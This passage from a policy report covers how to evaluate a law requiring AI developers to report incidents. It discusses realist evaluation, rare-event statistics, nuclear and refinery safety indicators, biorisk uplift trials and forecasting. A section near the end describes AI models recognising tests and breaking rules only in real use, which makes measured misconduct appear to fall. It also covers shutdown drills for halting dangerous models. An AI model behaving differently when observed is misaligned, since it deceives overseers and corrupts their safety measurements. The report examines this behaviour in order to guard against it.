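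Louart, Baldé and colleagues (2023) explain in *Realist Evaluation* that a policy produces its outcomes through how people react to the resources it offers, the sanctions it threatens or the opportunities it opens up. This reaction is the mechanism. Whether it occurs depends on the context, meaning circumstances outside the policy such as social norms or the state of people's organisation. Under mandatory reporting, for example, a mechanism could be an engineer's belief that a report will bring help, but not the reporting requirement itself.

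Evaluators express each such explanation as a configuration of context, mechanism and outcome. A fuller version also names the intervention and the people who react to it. The work has four stages:

1. Evaluators reconstruct the theory behind the policy from its documents and from interviews with the people running it.
2. They combine this with earlier research to draft configurations.
3. They test the drafts in the field. They can use statistics, but they also need interviews or similar methods, because a mechanism consists of people's reasoning.
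4. They revise the configurations into a theory that is general enough to apply to other policies of the same type.

For example, Louart and colleagues describe a study in six countries of a World Health Organization partnership that helps health ministries discuss reforms with other groups. One draft theory was that training and expert support would empower a ministry and create a shared understanding of how to govern. This would make discussions more inclusive, especially where the ministry and the WHO had a long relationship and stable staff. After the fieldwork, one explanation of how discussions start was that the partnership got people interested in working across sectors, provided they already recognised how much they depended on each other and how uncertain managing a health crisis would be. A government considering copying the partnership could check for those conditions first.

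Evaluators can complete the first two stages before a policy starts. They cannot finish a realist evaluation in advance, because they need data on outcomes to confirm any configuration. In the meantime, they can draft configurations that are specific enough for the data to show whether they are wrong.

### Three drafts for the reporting duty

The main choice in designing the reporting duty is whether the authorities may use a company's reports to punish it. The table has one draft for a non-punitive version and two for a version with penalties.

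| Version of the duty | Context | Mechanism | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authorities may not use reports in enforcement | Engineers can file reports without a lawyer's approval, and earlier notices have been useful to them | Engineers expect help and not blame, so they report early and speculate freely about causes | Many reports, with enough detail to find causes |
| Reports can lead to fines, and hiding an incident leads to larger ones | Outsiders rarely learn of incidents | Lawyers treat every report as evidence against the company and read "serious" as narrowly as they can | Few reports, which arrive late and contain little |
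| Reports can lead to fines, and hiding an incident leads to larger ones | Victims, auditors or whistleblowers often expose incidents | Executives decide that silence is riskier than reporting | Prompt reports that give the facts but say little about causes |

The two drafts with penalties have the same rule, but reporting fails in one and mostly succeeds in the other. If they are right, a government that wants to use reports in enforcement should first make it more likely that incidents will be discovered without a report. Even then, it would get less of the technical speculation that analysts need to find causes.

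The non-punitive draft could also work in a less favorable way. If the public body seldom follows up on reports, executives might see reporting as an easy way to gain immunity, and report many problems but fix few of them. A count of reports could not distinguish this outcome from one in which engineers trust the system. The number of reports can also rise while the number of incidents falls.

To test the drafts, evaluators need evidence about the mechanism as well as the outcome. They could measure the delay between an incident and its report, and how often an outsider found out first. Analysts who don't know which company wrote a report could rate whether its account of the cause is detailed enough to use. The companies' internal instructions on when to report would show whether lawyers approve every report. Evaluators should interview engineers and lawyers separately, because engineers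 may be less frank with the lawyers in the room.

A draft can predict the right outcome for the wrong reason. Suppose the non-punitive system produces detailed reports, as the draft predicted, but interviews show that lawyers approve every one and that companies file them to please a large customer rather than because of the immunity. A country that copied the immunity but had no such customers would probably not get the same detailed reports.

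### What 21 studies of public bodies found

*Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) shows what a realist analysis can produce. It examines how public organisations put principles such as fairness and transparency into practice. The paper is a realist synthesis, so its configurations come from existing studies rather than new fieldwork.

The researchers searched a research database in March 2024 and found 1,301 documents. They kept 89 after reading the abstracts, and 21 empirical studies after reading the full texts. Nine of the 21 studies involved Nordic countries. Most of the 21 concerned systems that help officials make decisions in areas such as welfare, immigration and education. The researchers extracted about 75 interventions from these studies, including audits, staff training, ethics boards and tools that explain a system's output.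 They linked each intervention to its context, mechanism and outcome.

The same measure often led to different results. Audits improved accountability and fairness where regulation was strong and the organisation could respond, because they encouraged staff to deal with problems in advance. In a fragmented organisation, an audit made the system look more open to outsiders without making anyone more accountable. Impact assessments improved transparency and privacy while a system was being designed, but these gains faded once the organisation put documentation ahead of action. Training sometimes helped staff understand an AI system, but sometimes made them rely on it too much.

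Across all the studies, Gagua and colleagues recorded failures of accountability as an unintended outcome 28 times and improved accountability as an intended outcome 14 times. These counts come from case studies that different researchers chose for different reasons, so they are not success rates. Still, they suggest that a measure's adoption is weak evidence that it works.

The researchers explain the differences by three dynamics:

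- **Organisational embeddedness.** Measures worked when they became part of people's roles and daily routines. Audits without follow-up and ethics boards without authority turned into symbols.
- **Power and expertise.** Technical teams often decided what an audit would cover or what fairness meant, and people who knew the service or its users had little say.
- **Trust and transparency.** Information about a system helped when people could interpret it and object. Otherwise it led to misplaced reliance or had only symbolic value. Existing trust also affected whether openness did any good.

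None of the 21 studies is about frontier developers, which differ in important ways from the organizations studied. Unlike a frontier developer, a welfare office does not race competitors to release a product, and it usually runs a system for a narrow purpose. The studies also cover fairness, privacy and accountability rather than models that escape control or help someone build a weapon.

The finding on embeddedness probably transfers best. Gagua and colleagues argue that measures are fragile when the technology is new, standards are missing and there is outside pressure for quick results. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. For the reporting duty, the finding suggests checking whether engineers report incidents through the system they already use to track faults, or whether a separate compliance team fills in a form weeks later.

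The finding on expertise, that technical staff in the public bodies had more influence than caseworkers, also seems relevant. Under the reporting duty, the imbalance would be between the developer and the public body. The developer would know far more about its model, so in practice it could decide what counts as the cause of an incident. The body would then circulate the developer's own diagnosis, which is a good reason to employ analysts who can challenge it.

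The finding on trust is harder to apply here because it is largely about officials and citizens who have to make sense of AI systems, whereas specialists would read most incident reports. It would matter more if the body published the reports, because a newspaper reader who sees that one company reported thirty incidents and another two could easily conclude that the second is safer.

### What a neat chart leaves out

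A chart whose arrows all point to the right cannot show feedback. Suppose the public body fines a developer over an incident that the developer reported. The next year, other developers report less, the analysts identify fewer causes and the notices become less useful, which gives developers even less reason to report. Rivalry between companies also creates feedback loops. A developer may be willing to make a fix that delays a release by three weeks, but change its mind when a competitor skips the fix.

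Companies also adapt to the rules. *Listening · Learning · Leading*, a report from the Penn Program on Regulation, contrasts regulators with violinists, whose strings don't move to avoid their fingers. Companies have managers who think strategically. Some follow the letter of a rule but not its spirit, and others try to hide that they are breaking it. Under the reporting duty, a developer might move risky tests to a partner that the law doesn't cover, which the arrows in the chart wouldn't reveal.

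Peter van der Knaap warns in Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell's collection *Theories of Change in Reality* (2024) that too much emphasis on expected causes and on what people can measure may lead policymakers and evaluators to miss whatever a theory of change omits. He still defends theories of change, because any theory must leave things out to give people a focus, and he thinks evaluating single policy measures remains worthwhile.

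In the same book, Patricia Rogers recommends treating the chart as an aid to thinking and not as a blueprint. Evaluators can draw uncertain links as dotted lines, mark points where a small change might have a large effect, and use several charts at different levels of detail. For the reporting duty, a second chart could show what affects one developer's decision to report, including last year's fines and what its rivals are doing. Rogers also advises against choosing indicators too early, because people then concentrate on what is easy to measure.

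Theories can change as well. Rogers cites the Asia Foundation, a development organisation that reviews the theory behind some of its programmes about every four months. In such a review, the AI body could notice that developers had moved tests to partners and add this to the chart. Rogers would judge staff by whether they learn and adapt sensibly, not by targets that no longer make sense.

This flexibility makes a policy harder to evaluate. If officials can revise the theory whenever results disappoint them, nobody can show that they were wrong. A simple safeguard is to keep every version of the chart, with its date and the reason for each change. Evaluators could then judge each period by the theory officials held at the time, and see whether they revised it before or after the disappointing results.

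### Explanations that fit any result

Realist evaluation is open to a similar complaint, that an evaluator with enough contexts and mechanisms to choose from can explain any result afterwards. When a government promises not to punish companies, for example, the evaluator can say that engineers trusted the promise if reports increase, or that the context was unsuitable if they don't.

The public-sector review gives this some support. Gagua and colleagues acknowledge that they often had to infer mechanisms because the studies rarely stated them, and that they sometimes couldn't tell whether a passage described a mechanism or a context. They also accept that unmeasured factors may have influenced both the interventions and the outcomes.

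They reply that such inference is a normal and necessary part of realist synthesis, and that they limited bias by keeping notes, reviewing each other's work and returning to the source material. They claim to offer plausible explanations, not definitive causes. Louart and colleagues add that evaluators should use several kinds of data and that fieldwork can refute a draft.

These replies are reasonable, but they don't fully answer the complaint. Careful notes make it easier to see how a reviewer reached an explanation, but they don't show that the explanation would have held up if the results had been different. A synthesis can do little about this, because reviewers choose their explanations after the studies have reported. Evaluators of a new AI law can publish their configurations before the law takes effect and say what evidence would count against each one. For example, the non-punitive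 draft would fail if engineers knew they had immunity and could file freely, had found earlier notices useful, and still left incidents unreported.

This discipline is more important because there are few frontier developers. They differ in size, country, ownership and products, so several contexts could explain why one company reports more than another. Evaluators should therefore commit to a few configurations and look for changes within the same company, such as a change in its reporting in the months after a rival pays a fine.

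The method also takes time and skill, and Louart and colleagues note that funders who expect a numerical estimate of impact may not know what to do with its results. Realist evaluators might establish that engineers report more freely when they have immunity, but officials deciding whether to keep the immunity will also want to know how many incidents it prevented. To estimate that, evaluators need a comparison and an outcome they can count.

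## Choosing indicators when the worst harms are rare

The London researchers could count injuries because house fires hurt people every year. The harms that worry AI legislators most, such as an epidemic from an engineered virus, may not happen for decades, with or without a law. Evaluators of a law meant to prevent these harms have to count something more frequent, called a leading indicator, and argue that it changes when the risk does.

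### How little a quiet decade proves

If a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 percent, an evaluator needs a catastrophe-free period long enough that it would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring if p were 1 percent. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 298, so the evaluator needs about 300 years without a catastrophe. Statisticians approximate this calculation with the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the annual probability at about 3/n after n years without an event.

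The shortcut is too rough for very short periods, but the full formula still works. After five years without an event, it gives an upper limit of 45 percent a year.

Pooling companies' records helps less than it seems to. Twelve developers would accumulate 300 company-years in 25 years, and if none had caused a catastrophe, an evaluator could put the upper limit on each company's risk at about 1 percent a year. But if all twelve companies were at that limit, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 11 percent a year. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for 25 years, which few people expect of AI.

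Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but detecting a change takes more of them than most people would guess. If a law halves the rate of incidents, and evaluators expect μ incidents in a period before it, they expect μ/2 in an equal period after it. When incidents occur independently, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose spread grows with its mean. Taking square roots largely removes this dependence, because the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 1/2 whatever the mean. The difference between two such square roots therefore has a standard deviation of about √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.707.

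Evaluators usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The expected difference then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations, where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the power:

√μ − √(μ/2) = 2.80 × 0.707

0.293 × √μ = 1.98

μ ≈ 46

To detect a halving of serious incidents, the evaluator needs about 46 expected incidents before the law and 23 after it. If there were four a year before the law, that means more than eleven years of records on each side. To detect a cut of a fifth, the evaluator would need about 352 before and 282 after. The evaluator would need even more if incidents came in clusters, as they often do. If one flaw in a shared tool causes five incidents in a week, they provide little more information than one would.

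### When better reporting looks like failure

The calculation assumes that evaluators see every incident, but they see only those that companies report. A law can change the share of incidents reported as well as the number that occur. If true incidents fall from 100 a year to 80 while the share reported rises from 20 percent to 60 percent, the number of reports the public body receives rises from 20 a year to 48, even though fewer incidents occur.

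The evaluator can correct for this only by estimating the share of incidents reported, for example with a second source. Suppose outside researchers independently find 20 incidents in the year before the law, and 4 of them also appear in the developers' reports. That suggests developers report about a fifth of incidents, so 20 reports imply roughly 100 incidents. If the researchers find another 20 the year after, and 12 appear in the reports, the estimated share is 60 percent, so 48 reports imply about 80 incidents.

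With so few matches, the estimates could easily be wrong by half. They will also be too optimistic if developers are more likely to report an incident once they know an outsider has found it. To reduce this bias, researchers could submit their findings to the public body before they tell the developer. The first comparison has to happen before the law takes effect, as part of the baseline.

### Near-accidents in nuclear power

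Nuclear regulators have worked on the problem of rare accidents for half a century. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to study precursors, which are events that could have damaged a reactor's core if more had gone wrong.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plants must by law report failures of safety equipment and other unusual events. Reviewers at a national laboratory discard about 85 percent of the reports, and analysts use a model of the plant to assess the rest. For an event such as a power cut, they calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. To use invented figures, if the emergency generators had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the operators then had a 1 in 1,000 chance of not restoring power in time, the probability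 would be 1 in 100,000. For a broken part, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it was broken. In both cases, the result must usually be at least one in a million to count as a precursor.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, a year with 165 plant reports. For 96 days, for example, an emergency generator at the Susquehanna plant could not have worked as required. Over ten years the NRC found 74 precursors, which gives analysts far more to study than accidents would. But two of the 74 accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, so a simple count is a poor measure of how dangerous a year was.

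The NRC found no significant upward trend over the decade and takes this as an indication that its oversight remains effective, which is a generous reading. With about 37 precursors in each half of the decade, the square-root method implies that comparing the two halves would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rose by roughly three quarters or more. A flat trend also doesn't show what would have happened under weaker oversight.

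Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable because the NRC has changed its methods. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes how the programme added a numerical threshold for the 1987 events, revised its screening rules for 1988 and adopted much more detailed plant models for 1994. He concludes that readers should not infer overall risk trends from the reports. An AI regulator that expects to revise its definition of an incident should therefore keep enough raw detail to count old cases again under the new definition.

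Precursor counts also miss faults that nobody has looked for. According to the GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay the shutdown needed to inspect for cracked tubing. The inspection, in 2002, revealed that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. The auditors called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

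AI regulators could copy the nuclear reporting duty more easily than the calculations. Sattison says compliance is "virtually absolute", because inspectors work at every plant and penalties are severe. He also says such a programme needs risk models good enough to give confidence that analysts have identified the possible routes to an accident. Nobody has such a model for AI. Analysts could instead record which safeguards failed in each incident and which could still have prevented serious harm. This would be crude, but it would distinguish an agent that a filter stopped at once from one that an engineer happened to notice.

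### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. BP's safety figures had been improving before the explosion. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that the company had significantly reduced personal injuries and had mistaken this for a sign that its process safety was also in order.

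Process safety means keeping dangerous materials contained and under control. Its failures have different causes from slips and falls, so handrails and hard hats reduce the injury rate without making an explosion less likely. Minor injuries are also much more common, so they make up most of the total.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) named process safety metrics as a key issue and called on BP to adopt new indicators. The oil and gas industry now collects separate data on process safety events. *Safety performance indicators* (2026), from the producers' association IOGP, includes accounts written by companies of both fatal events and events with high potential for harm. These accounts depend on what each company notices and admits.

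An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake by relying on figures on offensive or false answers to judge safety. Such answers are frequent, easy to count and worth reducing. But a filter that blocks insults doesn't keep an agent out of another company's server, so a drop in complaints about answers isn't evidence that the developer has its agents under control.

### Incident databases and breach counts

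Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather cases largely from news reports. They are useful for finding out what kinds of things go wrong, but poor for measuring whether AI is becoming safer, partly because journalists lose interest in familiar failures and partly because nobody knows how much AI use the cases came from.

Road safety statisticians account for exposure, the amount of use, by dividing deaths by miles driven. The NRC likewise tracks both the number of precursors and how often they occur. For AI agents, exposure could be measured in tasks completed. If incidents rise from 50 to 100 while tasks rise from 10 million to 50 million, the rate falls from 5 per million to 2. Agents have become safer per task, but the public suffers twice as many incidents. Legislators need both figures, since a law might aim to reduce either.

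The choice of denominator can determine whether the incident rate rises or falls. An agent that works for a day has more chances to cause an incident than one that works for a minute, so as tasks get longer, incidents per task could rise while incidents per hour fall. Developers hold all the usage data and treat much of it as a trade secret. A regulator could still ask for an index in which each company's use in the first year equals 100, which would reveal growth without revealing sales.

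Breach reports under privacy law have the advantage of being compulsory. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from under 7 to 52, too large an increase to be chance if the reports are independent of each other.

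The cause is harder to establish. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but a victim often can't tell whether an attacker used it. Companies may also have started looking harder for intrusions, and one breach at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports. If Japan had introduced a rule on AI and hacking in September, the October figures would have made it look disastrous, even if it had prevented hundreds of attacks. Breach forms could include fields for whether the intrusion came through a supplier, when it began and any evidence of automation, so that evaluators could count intrusions as well as reports.

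### Testing the controls directly

Evaluators can also measure whether safeguards work before anyone needs them, as nuclear operators routinely do. In October 2024 an emergency generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed during a 24-hour test, and the NRC lists the fault as a precursor although the plant had no emergency.

For AI, a comparable measure is the time it takes to halt a model that is behaving dangerously. An auditor could order a halt without warning and time it. The drill gives a result within an afternoon, and the developer can repeat it every month.

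A shutdown drill should measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the model stops. A system that stops a model one minute after an order is of little use if staff take three weeks to notice the problem and two days to agree on giving the order. A realistic drill would therefore start with a planted sign of trouble in the logs. The result would apply only to computers the developer controls, not to a stolen copy of the model.

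### Trials of how much AI helps novices

Some of the most careful measurements concern biological weapons, where a major fear is that AI will let untrained people do what only specialists could do before. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory.

A randomized trial in the summer of 2025 gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes, and nobody taught the participants the techniques. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against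 dangerous requests switched off. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI may still have helped, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few finished in either group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

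Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent, just short of statistical significance), and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

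Results depend heavily on the task chosen. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of computer-only work in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In the laboratory, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

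Such trials are also slow. One of the trial's leaders wrote, in an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, that the work cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while the participants were in the laboratory. The leader proposes running a trial perhaps twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do, and warns that a trial may underestimate the danger because novices need time to learn to use AI well. For example, two fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

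The trial measured what unprotected models add, which is its main limitation for evaluating a law. To evaluate a law on safeguards, the trial would need a third group using the publicly available versions. If people with unprotected models did better than people with only the internet, but the third group did not, the safeguards would explain the difference. METR says that adding a model to an existing trial is straightforward, but more groups require more participants. With a success rate of about 6 percent, detecting a doubling would take roughly 350 participants per group.

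### Asking forecasters about a world with the policy

No trial can measure how many epidemics a policy prevents, but evaluators can ask informed people to estimate the risk with and without the policy. The difference between the two estimates is a rough estimate of the policy's impact, and it is available before the policy starts.

For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised the estimate for thirteen possible AI capabilities, and for a world with safeguards. The safeguards included measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a law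 requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

| What the experts assumed | Median estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but both safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

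On these figures, the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Experience could hardly confirm or refute this. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 88 percent at an annual risk of 1.25 percent and 96 percent at 0.4 percent, so ten years without one would be almost equally likely with or without the safeguards. The 0.4 percent estimate also assumes both safeguards are in place, so a legislator who can pass only one needs a separate forecast for each.

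The experts got at least one checkable forecast wrong. Most expected AI to match the top virologists on the test only after 2030, but the institute and a partner found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* provides a better check. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial before anyone knew them.

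| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst predictions, although the groups were small and this was a single trial. A panel of only specialists may therefore be a poor choice. The medians also hide wide disagreement. When Parry and colleagues asked about the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference.

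Forecasts are more useful if some of them can be checked early. An evaluator could ask the same panel how many developers will adopt a certain fix within a year, or how a planned trial will turn out, and give more weight to the panelists who get these right. Good short-term forecasters could still be wrong about epidemics, but their record is better evidence of their judgment than their job titles are.

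### Checking whether an indicator is valid

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, applies the social science concepts of reliability and validity to the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which used test results to sort models into levels of catastrophic risk. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, for instance when different people use it, and valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. Kasirzadeh argues that passing tests in which experts attack a model can't guarantee that the model is safe, because the experts may be less inventive than real criminals and can try only a tiny part of what users might do.

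Reliability is fairly easy to check, because two analysts can classify the same fifty incidents separately and compare their answers. Validity takes more work to check, and an evaluator could test it in several ways before relying on an indicator.

One way to test an indicator is to check whether it predicts later incidents. If slow repairs are a leading indicator of serious incidents, the companies that were slowest this year should have more serious incidents next year. Where serious incidents are too rare, evaluators can test one level of severity at a time, starting with whether minor incidents predict moderate ones. Evidence at the highest level will always be weak. The NRC, for example, recorded only two precursors above its 1 in 10,000 mark in a decade, too few to establish what predicts them. With a dozen frontier developers, a correlation across companies could also be due to chance,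 so patterns within each company over time are better evidence.

Another test is to change safety deliberately and see whether the indicator responds. An auditor could plant ten harmless faults in a developer's systems and count how many appear in its incident log. If only two appear, the log is a poor measure of what goes wrong. The number of smoke alarms given away in London would have failed a similar test, because the giveaway did not increase the number of homes with a working alarm.

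Checking that the indicator stays constant when safety has not changed is just as useful. If the number of reported incidents doubles after a newspaper covers the reporting system or a developer doubles its customers, the evaluator is measuring publicity or sales.

Only expert judgement is available for the final step, from laboratory results to catastrophe. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Given that result, the panel's median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The panel evidently considers such trials relevant, but expects a fivefold gain in the laboratory to little more than double the risk outside it.

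### Why targets stop working

An indicator can stop being valid once people have a reason to improve their results on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies of AI testing and safety and treats many of the problems it finds as cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It uses an existing classification of four ways this can happen, all of which could affect a law that sets targets for AI developers.

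The simplest kind of failure comes from luck, and the classification calls it regressional. A regulator that rewards the company with the fewest incidents is partly rewarding luck, and that company's figures will probably be worse next year. An extremal failure occurs when people push a measure beyond its normal range. Repairing faults in a week instead of a month is usually an improvement, but a company that has to repair them in an hour will skip the testing. In a causal failure, the indicator is correlated with safety but doesn't cause it. Careful companies may have large safety teams, but forcing a careless company to hire fifty people won't necessarily make it careful. An adversarial failure is deliberate, as when managers record a serious incident as a minor one.

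Regulators can make gaming harder by pairing indicators so that gaming one worsens the other. A company can shorten its repair times with hasty patches, but the same faults will then return, and a regulator that also tracks repeat faults will notice. Random audits of closed cases help against reclassification. As with incident reports, it is also safer not to use figures collected for learning when deciding fines.

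Tests of AI models can also fail without any cheating. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used tests in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores had become too similar to tell the models apart. METR points out that companies could once help rule out biological risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Models now outperform experts on most of these tests, so the scores can no longer help rule out that risk.

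A different problem arises when models recognise that they are being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found happening more often. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10 percent of tasks it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, testers observe misconduct in 5 percent of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises nine tests in ten, they observe misconduct in 1 percent. A regulator would record an 80 percent improvement although behaviour in real use had not changed.

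Testers should therefore estimate how often a model recognises their tests and publish that estimate next to the test score. They can't just divide one by the other, because a model may recognise a test without showing it. A sounder check is to compare test results with a sample of the model's real work, reviewed under strict privacy rules. If misconduct falls in tests but not in the sample, the test score no longer measures how the model behaves in use.

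### A set of indicators for the reporting duty

Since any of these measures can fail, an evaluator needs several that fail for different reasons. The table lists a set for the previous section's duty to report AI incidents, with a test of halting added. Each indicator is paired with a second figure that would reveal the most likely misreading.

| Step in the chain | Indicator | Figure to read with it |
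|---|---|---|
| Developers notice incidents | Share of planted faults that staff find | Whether staff knew that a test was under way |
| Developers report them | Reports per million agent tasks | Share of incidents found by outsiders that developers had also reported |
| The public body finds causes and shares fixes | Days from a report to a notice | Share of notices that engineers say they could use |
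| Other developers adopt the fixes | Share of affected developers that adopt a fix within 60 days | Share of those fixes that an auditor confirms |
| Safeguards work when needed | Time from the first sign of trouble to a halted model in surprise drills | Share of drills in which the halt failed |
| Repeat incidents become rarer | Incidents with a cause that an earlier notice described | How many safeguards still stood in each case |
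| Harm falls | Injuries and financial losses from confirmed incidents | Forecasts of severe harm with and without the duty, and the forecasters' record |

Officials should write down in advance how they will interpret different combinations of results. Otherwise, a minister can cite whichever indicator has improved. More reports would be good news if the share of incidents reported had also risen and there were fewer repeat incidents, but bad news if that share had not changed and there were more repeats. A fall in reports would also be bad news if outsiders were still finding as many incidents as before.

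The indicators should also be in the law or its formal guidance from the start, because they are easily lost in negotiations, as happened during the drafting of the European code of practice. Seven indicators are probably close to the limit of what a small public body can collect well. If it has to cut some, it should keep the share of incidents reported, which is needed to interpret the report count, and the share of fixes adopted, which shows whether the notices have changed anything. Even the full set would not show how much of any change the law had caused, because that requires a comparison.

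## Finding a comparison when there are only a few firms

To estimate what would have happened without the policy, evaluators need a similar case that the policy did not cover. This could be another group of firms, the same firms before the policy took effect, or a combination of other countries.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) recommends that evaluators explore experiments first and drop only those that are infeasible or inappropriate. It also advises them to be open to designs that use statistics to find a similar comparison group, and to consider methods based on the theory of change when a policy is part of a complex system or has effects that are hard to predict.

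This guidance concerns the government's own use of AI, such as a chatbot on a public website. Officials can switch a chatbot on for some users and off for others, so experiments are often easy. A regulator has much less control over frontier developers, and there are far fewer of them than there are chatbot users. The order still makes sense for AI safety, but evaluators will run out of strong options sooner.

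| Design | What evaluators compare | What officials must arrange before the start |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Firms that won a lottery and firms that lost it | A list of everyone eligible, a recorded draw, and the same measurements for winners and losers |
| Staggered introduction | Firms already covered and firms still waiting | Start dates, ideally in an order drawn by lot, and measurements from everyone throughout |
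| Difference-in-differences | The change among covered firms and the change among other firms | Several measurements of both groups before anyone expects the policy |
| Cut-off | Cases just above a threshold and cases just below it | A threshold that firms cannot easily dodge, and data from below it |
| Synthetic control | One country or firm and a weighted mixture of others | Long, comparable records from places without the policy |
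| Interrupted time series | What happened and what the earlier trend predicted | Frequent measurements over a long period, with constant definitions |

### Random inspections in California

Safety regulators often inspect a workplace because someone has complained or been hurt. After a bad spell, the injury rate tends to fall whatever the inspector does, because of regression to the mean. From 1996 to 2006, however, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 workplaces that the agency had not chosen. Each comparison workplace was the closest in size among those in the same industry and region.

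Injuries at inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison firms, and their cost fell by 26 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, converted from the logarithmic scale that the study appears to use, run from about 2 to 16 percent for injuries and from 8 to 40 percent for costs. Levine (2012) added, in testimony to Congress under the same title, that the benefit lasted at least five years. Inspected firms were also slightly more likely to survive until 2006, though chance could explain the difference. The estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8 percent.

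Levine and colleagues measured injuries using insurance claims instead of employers' own injury logs, because inspections gave nobody a new reason to record claims. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, after regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. Evaluators of AI audits need a similarly independent measure, such as incidents that customers or outside researchers discover.

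The study is weaker than its title suggests. In a review with the same title, the US Department of Labor points out that the researchers did not know which list the agency had drawn from, so they couldn't tell which firms had been in the lottery but not picked. Some of their comparison firms may even have been picked but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. The department therefore classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate. If the agency had kept its lists, the researchers could have analysed a true experiment at almost no extra cost.

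Between 2001 and 2010, the federal safety agency used lotteries to choose which workplaces to inspect from among some of the country's most hazardous. In a later study, the same three researchers examined 13,251 of these workplaces, and this time they could identify the ones that weren't selected. According to Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, being selected reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over four years. The p-value was 0.07, so a result at least this extreme would occur 7 percent of the time if inspections had no effect.

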